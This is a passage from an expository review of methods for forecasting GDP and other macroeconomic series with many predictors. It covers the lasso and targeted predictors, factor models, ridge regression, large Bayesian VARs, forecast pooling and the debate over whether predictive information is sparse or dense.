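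The example also shows a drawback of the lasso, which cut the weight on new orders from 0.8 to 0.5 although nothing was wrong with that series. Statisticians have proposed several fixes. The relaxed lasso uses the ordinary lasso to choose the series, then re-estimates their weights with a smaller penalty. The adaptive lasso gives each series its own penalty, lighter for those that looked important in a preliminary estimate.

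### Grouped penalties for monthly data

Using monthly indicators to forecast quarterly GDP increases the number of weights to estimate. A forecaster who uses a year of data from each monthly series needs twelve weights per series, or 1,500 for a panel of 125. The usual remedy is mixed data sampling (MIDAS), which requires the monthly weights to follow a smooth curve. *Bayesian MIDAS Penalized Regressions* (Mogliani and Simoni, 2019) uses a cubic curve that must flatten out at zero in the oldest month, which leaves two parameters to estimate per series, or 250 for the panel.

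The lasso could still keep one of a series's two numbers and drop the other, which makes little economic sense. Because the two are closely related, the choice between them would also be close to random. Mogliani and Simoni therefore treated the numbers belonging to each series as a group and replaced the lasso penalty with

λ₁ × ‖b₁‖ + … + λₖ × ‖bₖ‖,

where ‖b‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of the group's weights. Suppose that a series has a total weight of 0.7 to divide between two closely related terms. The lasso penalty is the same whether one term takes all of it or each takes 0.35, so small accidents in the data settle the matter. The group measure is 0.70 in the first case and about 0.49 in the second, which favours using both. But a group as a whole can still have a weight of exactly zero, so a series enters or leaves the model complete.

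The sparse-group lasso mixes the two penalties. It can drop whole series and also simplify the curves of those that remain.

### Targeted predictors

Jushan Bai and Serena Ng combined selection with factor methods in 2008. In a standard factor forecast, the economist condenses a whole panel into a few common factors without using the target, then predicts the target from those factors. If half the panel consists of business surveys, the factors will largely reflect those surveys, whether or not the surveys help predict the target.

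Bai and Ng first used hard thresholding or a method such as the lasso to find the series that predicted the target, then extracted factors only from those series, which they called targeted predictors. They advised keeping no more than about 30, according to Jokubaitis and colleagues. Bai and Ng's main target was American consumer price inflation, so their results are not evidence about GDP. Later researchers applied the idea to GDP, mostly in Europe.

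### What pre-selection does to GDP forecasts

The clearest tests keep the forecasting method fixed and change only the list of series. Kitlinski and an de Meulen did this for euro-area GDP growth in the 36 quarters from 2005 to 2013. They built a large number of small regressions, each with one or two indicators, and averaged their forecasts, a technique known as forecast pooling. With 20 indicators this meant 230 regressions, and with all 132 it meant 8,910. They tried eight ways of averaging. The table gives MSFEs relative to an autoregressive benchmark for two of them, using forecasts made in the last of three monthly rounds, shortly before the first official GDP estimate:

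| Indicators kept | Average of all regressions | Average of the quarter of regressions with the best record |
|---|---|---|
| 4, by hard thresholding | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 20, by hard thresholding | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 10, by forward selection | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 30, by forward selection | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 60, by forward selection | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| All 132 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The medium set of 20 did best, and the very short lists did worst. In the first quarter of 2009, for example, when output fell by 2.9 percent, all the forecasts were too optimistic. The one based on 20 indicators missed by 0.3 percentage points, the one based on four by 1.45, and the one based on all 132 by almost 1. The list of four contained no production or sales figures and hardly any financial ones. Kitlinski and an de Meulen blame the large set's error on its surveys, which made up about half of its indicators.

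Hard thresholding surprisingly beat forward selection, which was supposed to be the more sophisticated rule. This may be because each regression here contained at most two indicators, so near-duplicates did no harm. Forward selection adds series that explain what the earlier picks left unexplained, and with only 24 quarters of data, that remainder soon becomes mostly noise. In a single regression with 20 predictors, the ranking of the two rules might have been different.

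The advantage of a shorter list also depended on how Kitlinski and an de Meulen averaged the regressions. When every regression counted equally, the top 30 from forward selection did no better than the full pool. The large gains came from a second round of selection, which discarded regressions with poor records. The 0.14 figure is the best of many combinations, chosen after the results were known. Even the improvement on the autoregressive benchmark was statistically significant only when they left out the Great Recession. They allowed for publication delays but used data as revised by mid-2014.

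Other European studies had similar results. *The Role of Indicator Selection in Nowcasting Euro Area GDP in Pseudo Real Time* (Girardi, Golinelli and Pappalardo, 2017) used factors estimated from a large panel to nowcast euro-area GDP. According to Kitlinski and an de Meulen, the paper concluded that targeting the predictors was an effective way to improve the nowcasts. An earlier paper by Bulligan, Marcellino and Venditti reached a similar conclusion for Italian GDP.

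Jokubaitis and colleagues forecast the components of GDP instead of the total, on the grounds that investment, consumption and trade behave differently and may need different predictors. They also proposed a new combination. The lasso first picks the series, the economist converts these into principal components (uncorrelated weighted averages of the series), and a second lasso chooses among the components. The table shows their results for American investment, the most volatile component, from 2005 to early 2019. The MSFEs are relative to a benchmark that uses only investment's own past:

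| Method | Nowcast | One quarter ahead | Two quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Lasso, then principal components | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Lasso, then dynamic factors | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Dynamic factors from all series | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Static factors from all series | 0.77 | 1.10 | 1.24 |

The third and fourth rows use the same factor method and differ only in the list of predictors, so comparing them tests targeted predictors directly. Pre-selection helped mainly at short horizons. It lowered the squared error by 28 percent for the nowcast, 14 percent one quarter ahead and about 1 percent two quarters ahead. When Jokubaitis and colleagues estimated the models on a 13-year moving window, pre-selection improved the nowcast even more, but it made the two-quarter forecast 12 percent worse than the one from all series.

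The exact length of the list mattered less. The combined method's root mean squared error for forecasts one quarter ahead stayed between 1.39 and 1.44 whether it started from 10, 15, 20 or 30 series.

Results for the four largest euro-area economies were more mixed. Factors from the whole panel sometimes beat the selected lists, for example for Spanish exports and French consumption. For Italian consumption, neither approach did much better than extrapolating from the past. Jokubaitis and colleagues attribute this to short and scarce data, which is a problem for a method that is most appealing when data are scarce.

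To forecast American GDP as a whole, Mogliani and Simoni used 125 monthly series from FRED-MD and nine daily or weekly series, most of them financial. Their data began in 1980, and they tested forecasts for the 72 quarters from 2000 to 2017. Their preferred model combined the grouped penalty with a spike-and-slab prior, which allows for the possibility that a series has no effect at all. It was more accurate than every rival for nowcasts and for forecasts one quarter ahead, including factor models, targeted factor models and averages of many single-indicator forecasts. But its lead over the best of them was small, and other methods did better at longer horizons. Mogliani and Simoni also used revised data and ignored publication delays, so a forecaster working at the time would have had less information.

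### When the pool grows

If a rule could reliably ignore useless series, adding candidates would never do much harm. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues, 2025) tests this with real-time data, using the sparse-group lasso to nowcast euro-area GDP from 64 economic and financial series and indicators built from news articles. The benchmark used only figures for the euro area as a whole. Adding the separate series for the 19 member countries to the same regression usually made the forecasts worse. Over 2016–2022, the squared error at the end of the quarter was 2.8 times as large as the benchmark's. Before the pandemic, adding the country series reduced the error by 43 percent at that horizon but increased it at the two earlier ones.

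They had more success when they used the country data differently. In one version, they forecast each country's GDP with weights common to all 19, then combined the national forecasts. Each extra country then adds observations but no new weights to estimate. At the end of the quarter, this version reduced the squared error over 2016–2022 by 56 percent, but in the sixteen quarters before the pandemic its squared error was almost five times the benchmark's. Separate models for each country did better in that calmer period, with a squared error 45 percent below the benchmark's.

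The pandemic dominates the longer comparison. The benchmark's typical error was about 0.18 percentage points before 2020 and 3.4 over the full period, and more than 99 percent of its total squared error came from the last twelve quarters. The figures for 2016–2022 therefore show which model best forecast an extraordinary collapse and rebound, and contain almost no information about normal times. In both periods, the results depended heavily on the inputs Babii and colleagues chose for the rule, and choosing them still requires judgement.

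### Unstable lists and stable forecasts

Critics of the lasso object that it chooses almost arbitrarily among series that move together. The two-predictor example shows how this happens if a survey of manufacturers takes the place of share prices. Suppose the survey's correlation with new orders is 0.95, and the separate slopes are 0.80 for new orders and 0.77 for the survey. With λ still at 0.6, new orders again get a weight of 0.5. Because of the 0.95 correlation, that weight already accounts for 0.475 of the survey's slope. The remaining 0.295 falls just short of the 0.3 needed to enter, so the survey gets a weight of zero.

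If the slopes were swapped, the survey would get 0.5 and new orders would get nothing. With 100 independent quarters and GDP growth that has a standard deviation of 2 points, chance typically moves the gap between the slopes by about 0.06, twice the gap in the example. So a forecaster who reran the rule with a few more years of data could easily get the other list.

But the two lists give similar forecasts. Their predictions differ by half the gap between the two scaled series, typically about 0.16 percentage points, while the forecasts themselves vary by about 0.5 points from quarter to quarter. Someone who only wants a forecast for next quarter has little reason to care which series produced it.

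Mogliani and Simoni found the same in a larger simulation. They generated 30 artificial monthly series, of which only five affected the target, and compared their preferred model with one built with the correct five. When the correlation between neighbouring series was 0.5, their model identified 96 percent of the relevant series. When the correlation was 0.95, it identified only 36 percent, yet its squared error went from 28 percent above the informed model's to 21 percent above. With 50 candidate series, the share of correct choices again fell sharply, while relative accuracy barely changed.

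This reply holds only while the series keep moving together, as they always did in the simulation. If new orders rose by one standard deviation in a quarter when the survey fell by one, one list would predict growth half a point above average and the other half a point below. Extracting components or factors from the selected series gives some protection, since it spreads the weight over several related series instead of putting it all on one. That may be partly why the combined methods did better than the plain lasso for American investment.

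The selected list also does not reliably show what drives GDP. When many candidates are close substitutes, the rule can select different series even if nothing in the economy has changed. Jokubaitis and colleagues noticed that some series predicted investment before the financial crisis and others after it. They suggested that the structure of the economy might have changed, which is possible, but substitution between similar series could also explain the result. A forecaster who publishes the selected series as the "drivers" of GDP may have to publish different ones next year, even if the forecast barely changes.

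## The case for using the whole panel

A forecaster who has both new orders and a closely related survey can average the two instead of choosing one. Averaging uses the information in both and partly cancels the errors specific to each. Forecasters who keep the whole panel apply the same idea to a hundred series or more.

### The argument

Economic series move together. In a recession, factories cut hours, households put off buying cars, builders take out fewer permits and lenders charge risky firms higher interest rates, all within a few months of one another. Chi and colleagues describe this strong co-movement as typical of macroeconomic data, and they attribute to it forecasters' greater reliance in this field on methods that use every series than on methods that pick out a few.

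The next premise is that each series measures the common movement with noise. For example, a strike cuts car production, a mild January lets builders start early, or a survey reaches an unusually optimistic group of firms. If such disturbances are mostly unrelated, they largely cancel out when a forecaster adds the series together, leaving the common movement.

Suppose that each of N series equals a common factor plus an idiosyncratic component. The factor has a variance of 1, and the idiosyncratic components are unrelated to one another and have a variance of s². In the average of the N series, the variance of the noise is only s²/N, so the factor accounts for this share of the average's variance:

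N / (N + s²).

The table gives the share for fairly clean series, where the factor explains half the variance of each one (s² = 1), and for noisy series, where it explains a tenth (s² = 9):

| Number of series | Clean series | Noisy series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 91% | 53% |
| 30 | 97% | 77% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% |

With clean series, ten are nearly enough, and adding another ninety raises the share of the common factor's variance they capture by only 8 percentage points. With noisy series, adding ninety raises that share by 39 points. The case for a large panel is therefore strongest where good indicators are hard to find. However, adding series reduces the noise more slowly if their idiosyncratic components are correlated.

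Forecasters who use the whole panel don't have to know in advance which series predict GDP well. A useless series in a panel of 100 carries about a hundredth of the weight, so it does little harm to the forecast, whereas it would carry a fifth of the weight in a set of five.

Averaging the series helps only if GDP growth depends on what they share. If growth depended on something specific to building permits, averaging permits with 99 other series would remove the information the forecaster needed.

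### Principal-component factors

The best-known way to use a whole panel is to condense it into a few common factors and forecast from those. The forecaster first removes trends, usually by converting each series to growth rates or changes, and then standardises each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without standardisation, the most volatile series would dominate the factors merely because of their units.

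The forecaster then extracts the principal components. The first is the weighted sum of the series with the largest possible variance, given that the squared weights add up to 1. The second has the largest variance among the weighted sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This procedure finds common movements because a sum has a large variance when its parts rise and fall together.

If 100 standardised series all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, their variances add up to 100. The first principal component weights every series equally and has a variance of 50.5, so it captures about half of the panel's total variance. The other 99 components have a variance of 0.5 each. In real panels, the correlations vary more and there are usually several strong components. One may follow output and jobs, for example, and another prices.

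Finally, the forecaster regresses the target on the first few components, or factors, and on its own past values:

y(t+h) = a + c₁y(t) + c₂y(t−1) + … + b₁F₁(t) + … + bᵣFᵣ(t) + error.

Here y(t+h) is usually average growth over the next h periods. Leroux, Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2017), in *Forecasting economic activity in data-rich environment*, reselected the number of factors and lags for each forecast using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each extra coefficient.

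An equation with four factors and two lags of growth has six predictors, however many series went into the factors. By the formula in the first section, six predictors raise the expected squared error by only about 6 percent with 100 quarters of data. Estimating the factors adds some error, but Stock and Watson proved that this error becomes negligible when both the number of series and the number of dates are large.

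### Ridge regression

Ridge regression keeps every series in a single equation and limits estimation error through shrinkage. It chooses the weights that minimise

(1/T) × the sum of (y − b₁x₁ − … − bₖxₖ)² + λ × (b₁² + … + bₖ²).

As the comparison with the lasso showed, a penalty on squared weights shrinks them without setting any to zero. Its effect on a panel is easier to see if we rewrite the regression in terms of principal components. The full set of components contains the same information as the original series, and the squared weights have the same sum either way. Because the components are uncorrelated, we can work out the weight on each one separately.

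Suppose that a component has variance d and that least squares would give it a slope of c. Choosing b instead adds d(c − b)² to the average squared miss, and the penalty is λb². The total is smallest when

b = c × d / (d + λ).

Ridge therefore keeps every principal component but multiplies its slope by d/(d + λ), which is close to 1 for strong components and close to 0 for weak ones. In the panel of 100 series, with λ = 5, the first component keeps 91 percent of its slope and each of the others keeps 9 percent. A regression on one factor would keep the first component's full slope and drop the other components.

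It makes sense to shrink the weak components most. A component that has hardly varied offers little evidence about how GDP responds to it, so its least-squares slope is mostly estimation error.

The two methods become more alike as the panel grows. With 200 series and the same correlations, the first component's variance rises to 100.5, while the others stay at 0.5. If λ rises from 5 to 7, the first component keeps 93 percent of its slope and the others keep about 7 percent. If λ keeps rising, but more slowly than the number of series, the first component's share approaches 100 percent and the others' approaches zero. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin proved a general version of this in 2008. When a few factors drive the panel, the ridge forecast converges on the factor forecast as the numbers of series and observations grow, if the penalty grows at a suitable rate. They also found that ridge,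 lasso and factor forecasts were similar in practice, although the lasso's choice of series was unstable.

Weak components can still be useful. One example is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which is a weak component because the two rates mostly move together. If their correlation is 0.95, their sum corresponds to a component with a variance of 1.95 and their difference to one with a variance of 0.05. With λ = 0.5, ridge keeps 80 percent of the slope on the first and 9 percent of the slope on the second. Compilers of panels address this by including the gap as a separate series. That requires knowing that the gap matters, so even the whole-panel approach relies on some judgement.

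### Large Bayesian vector autoregressions

A vector autoregression has one equation for each series, relating it to the past values of every series in the set. With 130 series and 12 monthly lags, each equation has 1,560 coefficients plus a constant, and the whole system has more than 200,000. No macroeconomic dataset is long enough to estimate these by least squares.

The Bayesian version starts from a prior, an assumption about the coefficients made before looking at the data. A common prior is that each series equals its latest value plus a random change, and that the other series have no effect on it. The stronger the evidence in the data, the further the estimates can move from the prior. This works much like ridge regression, except that the coefficients shrink towards their prior values instead of all towards zero.

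The amount of shrinkage depends on the variance v that the prior gives each coefficient, and v has to fall as the forecaster adds series. Suppose the target and the predictors are standardised, and the prior treats the n coefficients as independent draws with mean zero and variance v. Before seeing any data, the forecaster is then assuming that the part of the target explained by the predictors has a variance of n × v. With 10 predictors and v = 0.05, that is 0.5, or half of the target's variance. With 100 predictors and the same v, it is 5, or five times the target's actual variance. To keep it at one half, the forecaster must reduce v to 0.005, which is equivalent to making λ ten times as large in a ridge regression.

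Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin, whose 2010 paper helped to popularise these large systems, tightened the prior until the larger model fitted past values of a few key variables only as closely as a small model did. The extra series could therefore change the forecast without giving the model more freedom to fit noise.

### Forecast pooling

Forecast pooling, which Kitlinski and an de Meulen used for the euro area, averages many small models instead of putting the whole panel into one equation. If the forecasts are equally accurate, with an error variance of 1, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the average of M forecasts has an error variance of

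r + (1 − r)/M.

If each forecast's error has a variance of 1 and the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging 10 forecasts lowers the error variance to 0.82, and averaging 1,000 lowers it only to 0.80. Averaging reduces the errors specific to each model but not those that all the models share, such as a failure to foresee a pandemic.

Leroux and colleagues tried several ways of averaging forecasts. The simplest gives all forecasts equal weight. Others take the median or drop the most extreme forecasts. Another weights each forecast in inverse proportion to its past MSFE, so a forecast with an MSFE of 1 gets twice the weight of one with an MSFE of 2. In one version they also discounted old errors by 5 percent a month, so an error from two years ago counts about 29 percent as much as a new one.

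They also used complete subset regression, which runs up to 20,000 regressions, each on a different set of 1, 10 or 20 series from the panel, and averages the results. Larger sets recover more of the common factor's effect. If the factor explains half of a series's variance, a regression on that series alone recovers only half of the effect, because the noise in the series dilutes the relationship. Averaging thousands of these forecasts cancels the noise but still leaves the effect at half its true size. A regression on 20 such series recovers 20/21 of the effect. Its coefficients are poorly estimated, but averaging over many regressions removes much of that error.

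### How these methods have performed

Stock and Watson's 2002 work is the starting point for most later tests. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, they condensed 215 monthly American series into a few principal components and forecast eight series 6, 12 and 24 months ahead, over the period from 1970 to 1998. The eight series did not include GDP, but they did include four monthly measures of real activity, among them industrial production and employment, and four price indexes. The principal-component forecasts outperformed autoregressions, small vector autoregressions and models based on leading indicators. The last comparison is especially relevant here because many later studies compare the whole panel only with forecasts that use no indicators.

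Leroux and colleagues ran a similar test with 134 series and a longer period, from 1970 to 2014. They estimated each model on roughly the ten years before the forecast, so they had more series than months. The table gives MSFEs relative to an autoregressive benchmark:

| Method | Industrial production, 1 month | Industrial production, 12 months | Employment, 1 month | Employment, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
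| Autoregression plus a few selected series | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| Principal-component factors | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Complete subset regression, 1 series each | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| Complete subset regression, 20 series each | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Equal average of all methods | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Average weighted by past record | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

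Nearly every method that used the panel beat the benchmark, and the averages did best overall. Subsets of 20 series improved the forecast a lot, while subsets of one improved it only a little, which is consistent with the argument about dilution. The model with a few selected series was no better than the autoregression. This is only weak evidence against a short list, because just one selection was tested and another might have done better.

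Selecting predictors before extracting factors brought no consistent gain. For industrial production three months ahead, factors from lasso-selected series had a relative MSFE of 0.73, compared with 0.80 for factors from the whole panel. Twelve months ahead, the factors from lasso-selected series did worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.65.

The pooled forecasts performed best in ordinary times. In recessions, factor models were usually the most accurate. Six months ahead, the best factor model had a relative MSFE for industrial production of 0.48 in recessions, compared with 0.72 for the best method outside recessions. An average always includes some forecasts that are too optimistic in a downturn. Leroux and colleagues noticed that their most pessimistic forecasts tracked production best in slumps such as 2007–09, but a forecaster would have had to know that a slump was under way to rely on them.

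These gains were limited to measures of real activity. For changes in inflation, a simple model with no outside predictors beat nearly all the methods that used the panel.

For GDP itself, the most useful results come from Goulet Coulombe and colleagues. Besides their monthly tests, they used 248 quarterly American series from 1960 to 2018 to forecast GDP and its components. They published the ratio of typical errors, which I have squared here to give relative MSFEs for the standard factor regression:

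| Quarters ahead | GDP | Consumption | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.83 |

The panel reduced the squared error for GDP by about a third at horizons of two to four quarters. The reduction one quarter ahead was smaller and not statistically significant, and there was none two years ahead. Much of the benefit came in recessions. Two years ahead, the factor model's MSFE relative to the autoregression was 0.51 in recessions but 1.00 over the whole period, so the model must have done worse than the autoregression outside recessions.

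This is good evidence that the panel contains information about GDP that past growth does not. But the data-poor models in the comparison used only past growth, so the comparison does not show whether a forecaster needs all 248 series or could do as well with a short list of indicators.

Ridge did much worse than one might expect from the theory of De Mol and colleagues. One quarter ahead, ridge regressions on the raw series had typical GDP errors 8 or 19 percent larger than the autoregression's, depending on how Goulet Coulombe and colleagues chose the penalty. The lasso also did no better than the autoregression at most horizons. Ridge applied to the factors did about as well as the ordinary factor regression. The theorem concerns very large samples with a suitable penalty, but a forecaster has a couple of hundred quarters and must also estimate the right penalty. In the monthly tests,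 too, no alternative form of shrinkage beat the factor model on average.

The two studies report different results for industrial production twelve months ahead, although Leroux and Stevanovic worked on both and the panels are nearly the same. At that horizon, the factor regression's relative MSFE is 0.65 in Leroux and colleagues and 1.01 in Goulet Coulombe and colleagues. One month ahead, it is just under 0.9 in both. The later study starts its test in 1980 instead of 1970, and estimates each model on all earlier data instead of the last ten years. Either change could explain the gap. With results this far apart, a forecaster should not count on reducing MSFE by a third twelve months ahead. Both studies used revised data, so neither shows how the methods would have performed in real time.

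### How much complexity the data support

Chi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how heavily to shrink. They used 130 monthly series to forecast the change in the American unemployment rate one month ahead. They forecast a range of percentiles rather than a single figure, using neural networks that could reduce to linear equations. They chose the settings on data from 1980 to 1999 and tested them on data from 2000 onward.

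Chi and colleagues measured complexity by how much a model's forecasts varied over the first estimation sample. On their index, 0 means a constant forecast and 1 means the variation the model would show without any penalty. Forecasts were best at about 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, the average absolute error of the central forecast was 6 percent lower than a constant forecast's, but at 1 it was 50 percent higher. So the panel was useful only when the penalty removed most of the model's capacity to fit past data.

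A gain of 6 percent is small and could be due to chance. The panel was more informative about the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment. For the 95th percentile, the level that the change in unemployment should exceed in only one month in twenty, the loss was 29 percent lower than with a constant, though a constant is an easy benchmark to beat. The results show that shrinkage is essential with 130 series, but not whether ten well-chosen series would have done as well.

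Allowing for nonlinear relationships made almost no difference. At the same level of complexity, the linear version improved the central forecast by 7 percent, slightly more than the full network did. The two versions also produced nearly identical forecasts for unemployment a year ahead and for industrial production.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for their monthly targets, where nonlinear methods brought large gains, especially at long horizons. They mainly used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and a nonlinear form of ridge regression. The choice of method may explain part of the disagreement, but they also found gains with neural networks. The two studies are closer on GDP, for which Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found no statistically significant average effect of nonlinearity. However, a random forest fed with factors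 reduced the squared error by about a quarter two years ahead, a horizon at which the linear factor model had failed.

### Explaining a forecast from 130 series

Critics object that nobody can explain a forecast built from 130 series. A finance minister who asks why the forecast has fallen will not be satisfied to hear that the second principal component changed.

For linear methods, the forecaster can give a better answer. Each factor is a weighted sum of the series, and the forecast is a weighted sum of the factors and past growth. If we leave past growth aside, the forecast's distance from its average is therefore

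w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

where each x is a standardised series and each w its overall weight. The forecaster can add up these terms by group and report, for example, that housing is taking 0.4 points off the forecast while the labour market is adding 0.2. Ridge regressions and equally weighted pools of linear models allow the same breakdown.

Forecasters can also trace changes in the GDP forecast to individual data releases. A vector autoregression produces a forecast for every series in the panel, so they can compare each new figure with the model's projection. If employment growth has an overall weight of 0.05 and comes in two standard deviations above the projection, it raises the GDP forecast by 0.1 points. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published its nowcast with a list of each release's effect.

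These breakdowns are exact, but individual weights can be hard to interpret. Suppose retail sales have a weight of 0.10 in the first factor and 0.15 in the second, and the GDP equation gives the factors coefficients of 0.5 and −0.4. The overall weight on retail sales is then 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01, so strong sales slightly lower the forecast. The negative weight is a by-product of how the two factors divide up the movements of the whole panel, not evidence that retail sales harm the economy. Reporting by group hides most such oddities, because they tend to be small and to offset one another. But the breakdown explains only how the model arrived at the forecast, and the minister probably wanted to know more than that.

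## Is predictive information concentrated in a few series?

A short list of predictors leaves out little information about future growth if a few series carry most of it, but leaves out a lot if many series each carry a little, as the first section's example with fifty predictors showed. Economists call a model sparse if only a few predictors have non-zero coefficients, and dense if many have small ones. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (2019) uses the term approximate sparsity for a looser version of sparsity, in which the other coefficients only have to be very small.

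The lasso assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few series have predictive power, while ridge regression assumes that many do. Neither method can show which assumption is right. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2017) uses a model that allows for both possibilities and estimates the degree of sparsity from the data. The final version, published in 2021, has the subtitle "The Illusion of Sparsity", and economists have argued about it since.

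### A model that allows for both

The model is a linear regression with a spike-and-slab prior. For each predictor i,

bᵢ = 0 with probability 1 − q,

bᵢ is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²γ² with probability q.

The spike is the probability that a coefficient is exactly zero, and the slab is the distribution of its other possible values. All the predictors are on the same scale, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The inclusion probability, q, controls how many predictors enter the model, while γ controls shrinkage, with a smaller γ pulling the included coefficients closer to zero. When q = 1, every series stays in and the model becomes a ridge regression.

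Giannone and colleagues estimated q and γ separately because selection and shrinkage both guard against overfitting. A model that can only select must drop predictors to avoid overfitting, so it tends to look sparse even if every series carries some information. A model that can only shrink always looks dense. A model that can do both can avoid overfitting with either many small coefficients or a few large ones.

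They also tried not to favour either outcome in advance. They treated every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and did the same for R², the share of the target's variance that the predictors explain. For k predictors, the two settings imply

R² = qkγ² / (qkγ² + 1).

If R² is one half, qkγ² must equal 1. With 130 candidates, the typical size of a non-zero coefficient is then 0.09 noise standard deviations if all of them matter, 0.18 if 30 do and 0.45 if only five do. The prior therefore implies smaller coefficients in larger models, but it does not penalise a model for its size.

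### The result for industrial production

Their main macroeconomic application was predicting the monthly growth of US industrial production, using 130 predictors from FRED-MD and 659 monthly observations from February 1960 to December 2014. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each value of q is. It peaked near 0.23, which corresponds to about 30 predictors. Models with very few predictors or nearly all of them fitted worse, so by this estimate a medium-sized set is best.

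Giannone and colleagues found no series that the model systematically left out. Different combinations of predictors fitted about equally well, perhaps because so many series are close substitutes, as new orders and the survey of manufacturers were in the lasso example. The result therefore does not identify a particular set of 30 series, which would have required inclusion probabilities near one for about 30 predictors and near zero for the other 100.

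"Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity" finds that some predictors stand out more clearly when only models with a low q, the probability of including each predictor, are considered. A researcher who assumes from the start that few series matter will therefore get a clearer list of predictors, and may credit the data with a pattern that came partly from the assumption, which is the illusion the subtitle refers to.

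The method can detect strong sparsity. In one of their five other applications, on murder rates in American states, the posterior for q concentrated near zero. One of the 284 candidate controls appeared in 65 percent of the models, and nearly all the others rarely did.

### Simulations and forecasts

To check that the method could recover the true share of relevant predictors, Giannone and colleagues generated artificial data with 100 predictors and 200 observations. Either 5, 10 or all 100 predictors mattered, and together they explained 5, 25 or 50 percent of the target's variance. At 25 and 50 percent, the estimates of q clustered around the true share. At 5 percent they clustered near zero regardless of the true share, so the method errs towards sparsity when prediction is hard. The lasso was fairly accurate only when few predictors mattered and they explained much of the variance. When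 all 100 mattered, it dropped far too many.

The method also worked when the coefficients followed a different distribution and the noise was more erratic. This matters because real coefficients need not follow the assumed normal slab.

They then ran an out-of-sample test on industrial production. They estimated the models on data to the end of 1969, forecast the months of 1970, added that year to the sample and repeated this through 2014. The first round had only 119 months of data for 130 predictors. Their full method averages over models of all sizes, weighting each by its posterior probability. They compared it with averages over models with at most five or ten predictors, with the single best model of each size, and with several versions of the lasso and other selection rules.

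The averages of small models forecast worse than the full average, and picking one small model usually forecast worse still. Only a few selection rules did slightly better than averaging. But the differences were moderate. The mean squared errors of all these methods were roughly between 0.76 and 0.89 on a common scale, so the worst was at most about 17 percent above the best.

With hindsight, Giannone and colleagues found a single model whose squared error was about 20 percent below that of the full average. They caution that this partly reflects luck, since they chose the model after seeing all the test results. No forecaster could have identified it at the time.

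### Fava and Lopes's reply

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, argued that the prior pushes the results towards density. They re-estimated the model on five of the six datasets. For two of these, on the stock market and on growth across countries, they also examined the sizes of the included coefficients, which the original paper had not shown, and found that many were very close to zero.

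A tiny coefficient is hard to distinguish from zero in these data. If a predictor's true coefficient is 0.02 noise standard deviations, 659 months of data typically make the model that includes it only about 1.14 times as likely as the model that omits it. For a coefficient of 0.2, the ratio is about 500,000. The model may therefore include a nearly useless series quite often, which raises the estimate of q without changing the forecast much.

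Their first experiment tested this by adding two series of random numbers to each dataset. For industrial production, the model included one of them 12 percent of the time and the other 21 percent, not far below the average of about 23 percent for the real series. If 100 of the 130 real series were equally useless and were each included about 17 percent of the time, they would make up about 17 of the 30 series in a typical model. The results were worse elsewhere. In the stock-market data, one random series was included 71 percent of the time, the third-highest rate of 18. Each dataset had only one pair of random series, so another draw could have given different figures.

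In the second experiment, Fava and Lopes replaced the normal slab with a Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal but makes very large coefficients more likely. With the heaviest tails they tried, only seven of the 130 predictors of industrial production had inclusion probabilities above 50 percent, a result an economist could easily read as a sparse model. Some series that the normal version had often included dropped out, while others remained.

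But the average model can contain many more than seven series even if only seven have inclusion probabilities above 50 percent. If those seven had probabilities of 80 percent and the other 123 had 15 percent, the average model would contain 24 series, not far from the original 30. Most predictors were below 50 percent with the normal slab too. The experiment does establish that which series rank highest depends on the prior, and this makes any single list even harder to trust.

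The third experiment was a simulation with 68 observations and 16 predictors, only three of them relevant. When those three explained about 78 or 46 percent of the target's variance, the model identified all three correctly. At about 28 percent, it began to miss one of them and to include irrelevant series. The version with a Student-t prior included fewer irrelevant series but missed the third relevant one more often, so neither prior was clearly better.

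These results look less favourable than the original simulations, but Fava and Lopes used a sample a third of the size and drew only one artificial dataset, varying its noise. The industrial production sample was almost ten times as long, so the simulation is more relevant to the small stock-market dataset it was built to resemble.

Fava and Lopes state that they do not contradict the original conclusion, and they agree that economists should not simply assume sparsity. They object that this particular prior cannot determine whether sparsity is present. For industrial production, the estimate of 30 predictors now looks less reliable, since it may include many series that contribute almost nothing. The finding that nobody can identify the right predictors has held up better.

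### Weak signals, and models with both parts

Later work has questioned whether comparing sparse and dense methods can show if predictive information is concentrated in a few series. Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, show that ridge regression can beat the lasso even when most coefficients are zero, if the rest are small. In their theory, when the predictors explain very little, ridge still improves on a forecast that ignores them, while the lasso can at best match that forecast by setting every coefficient to zero.

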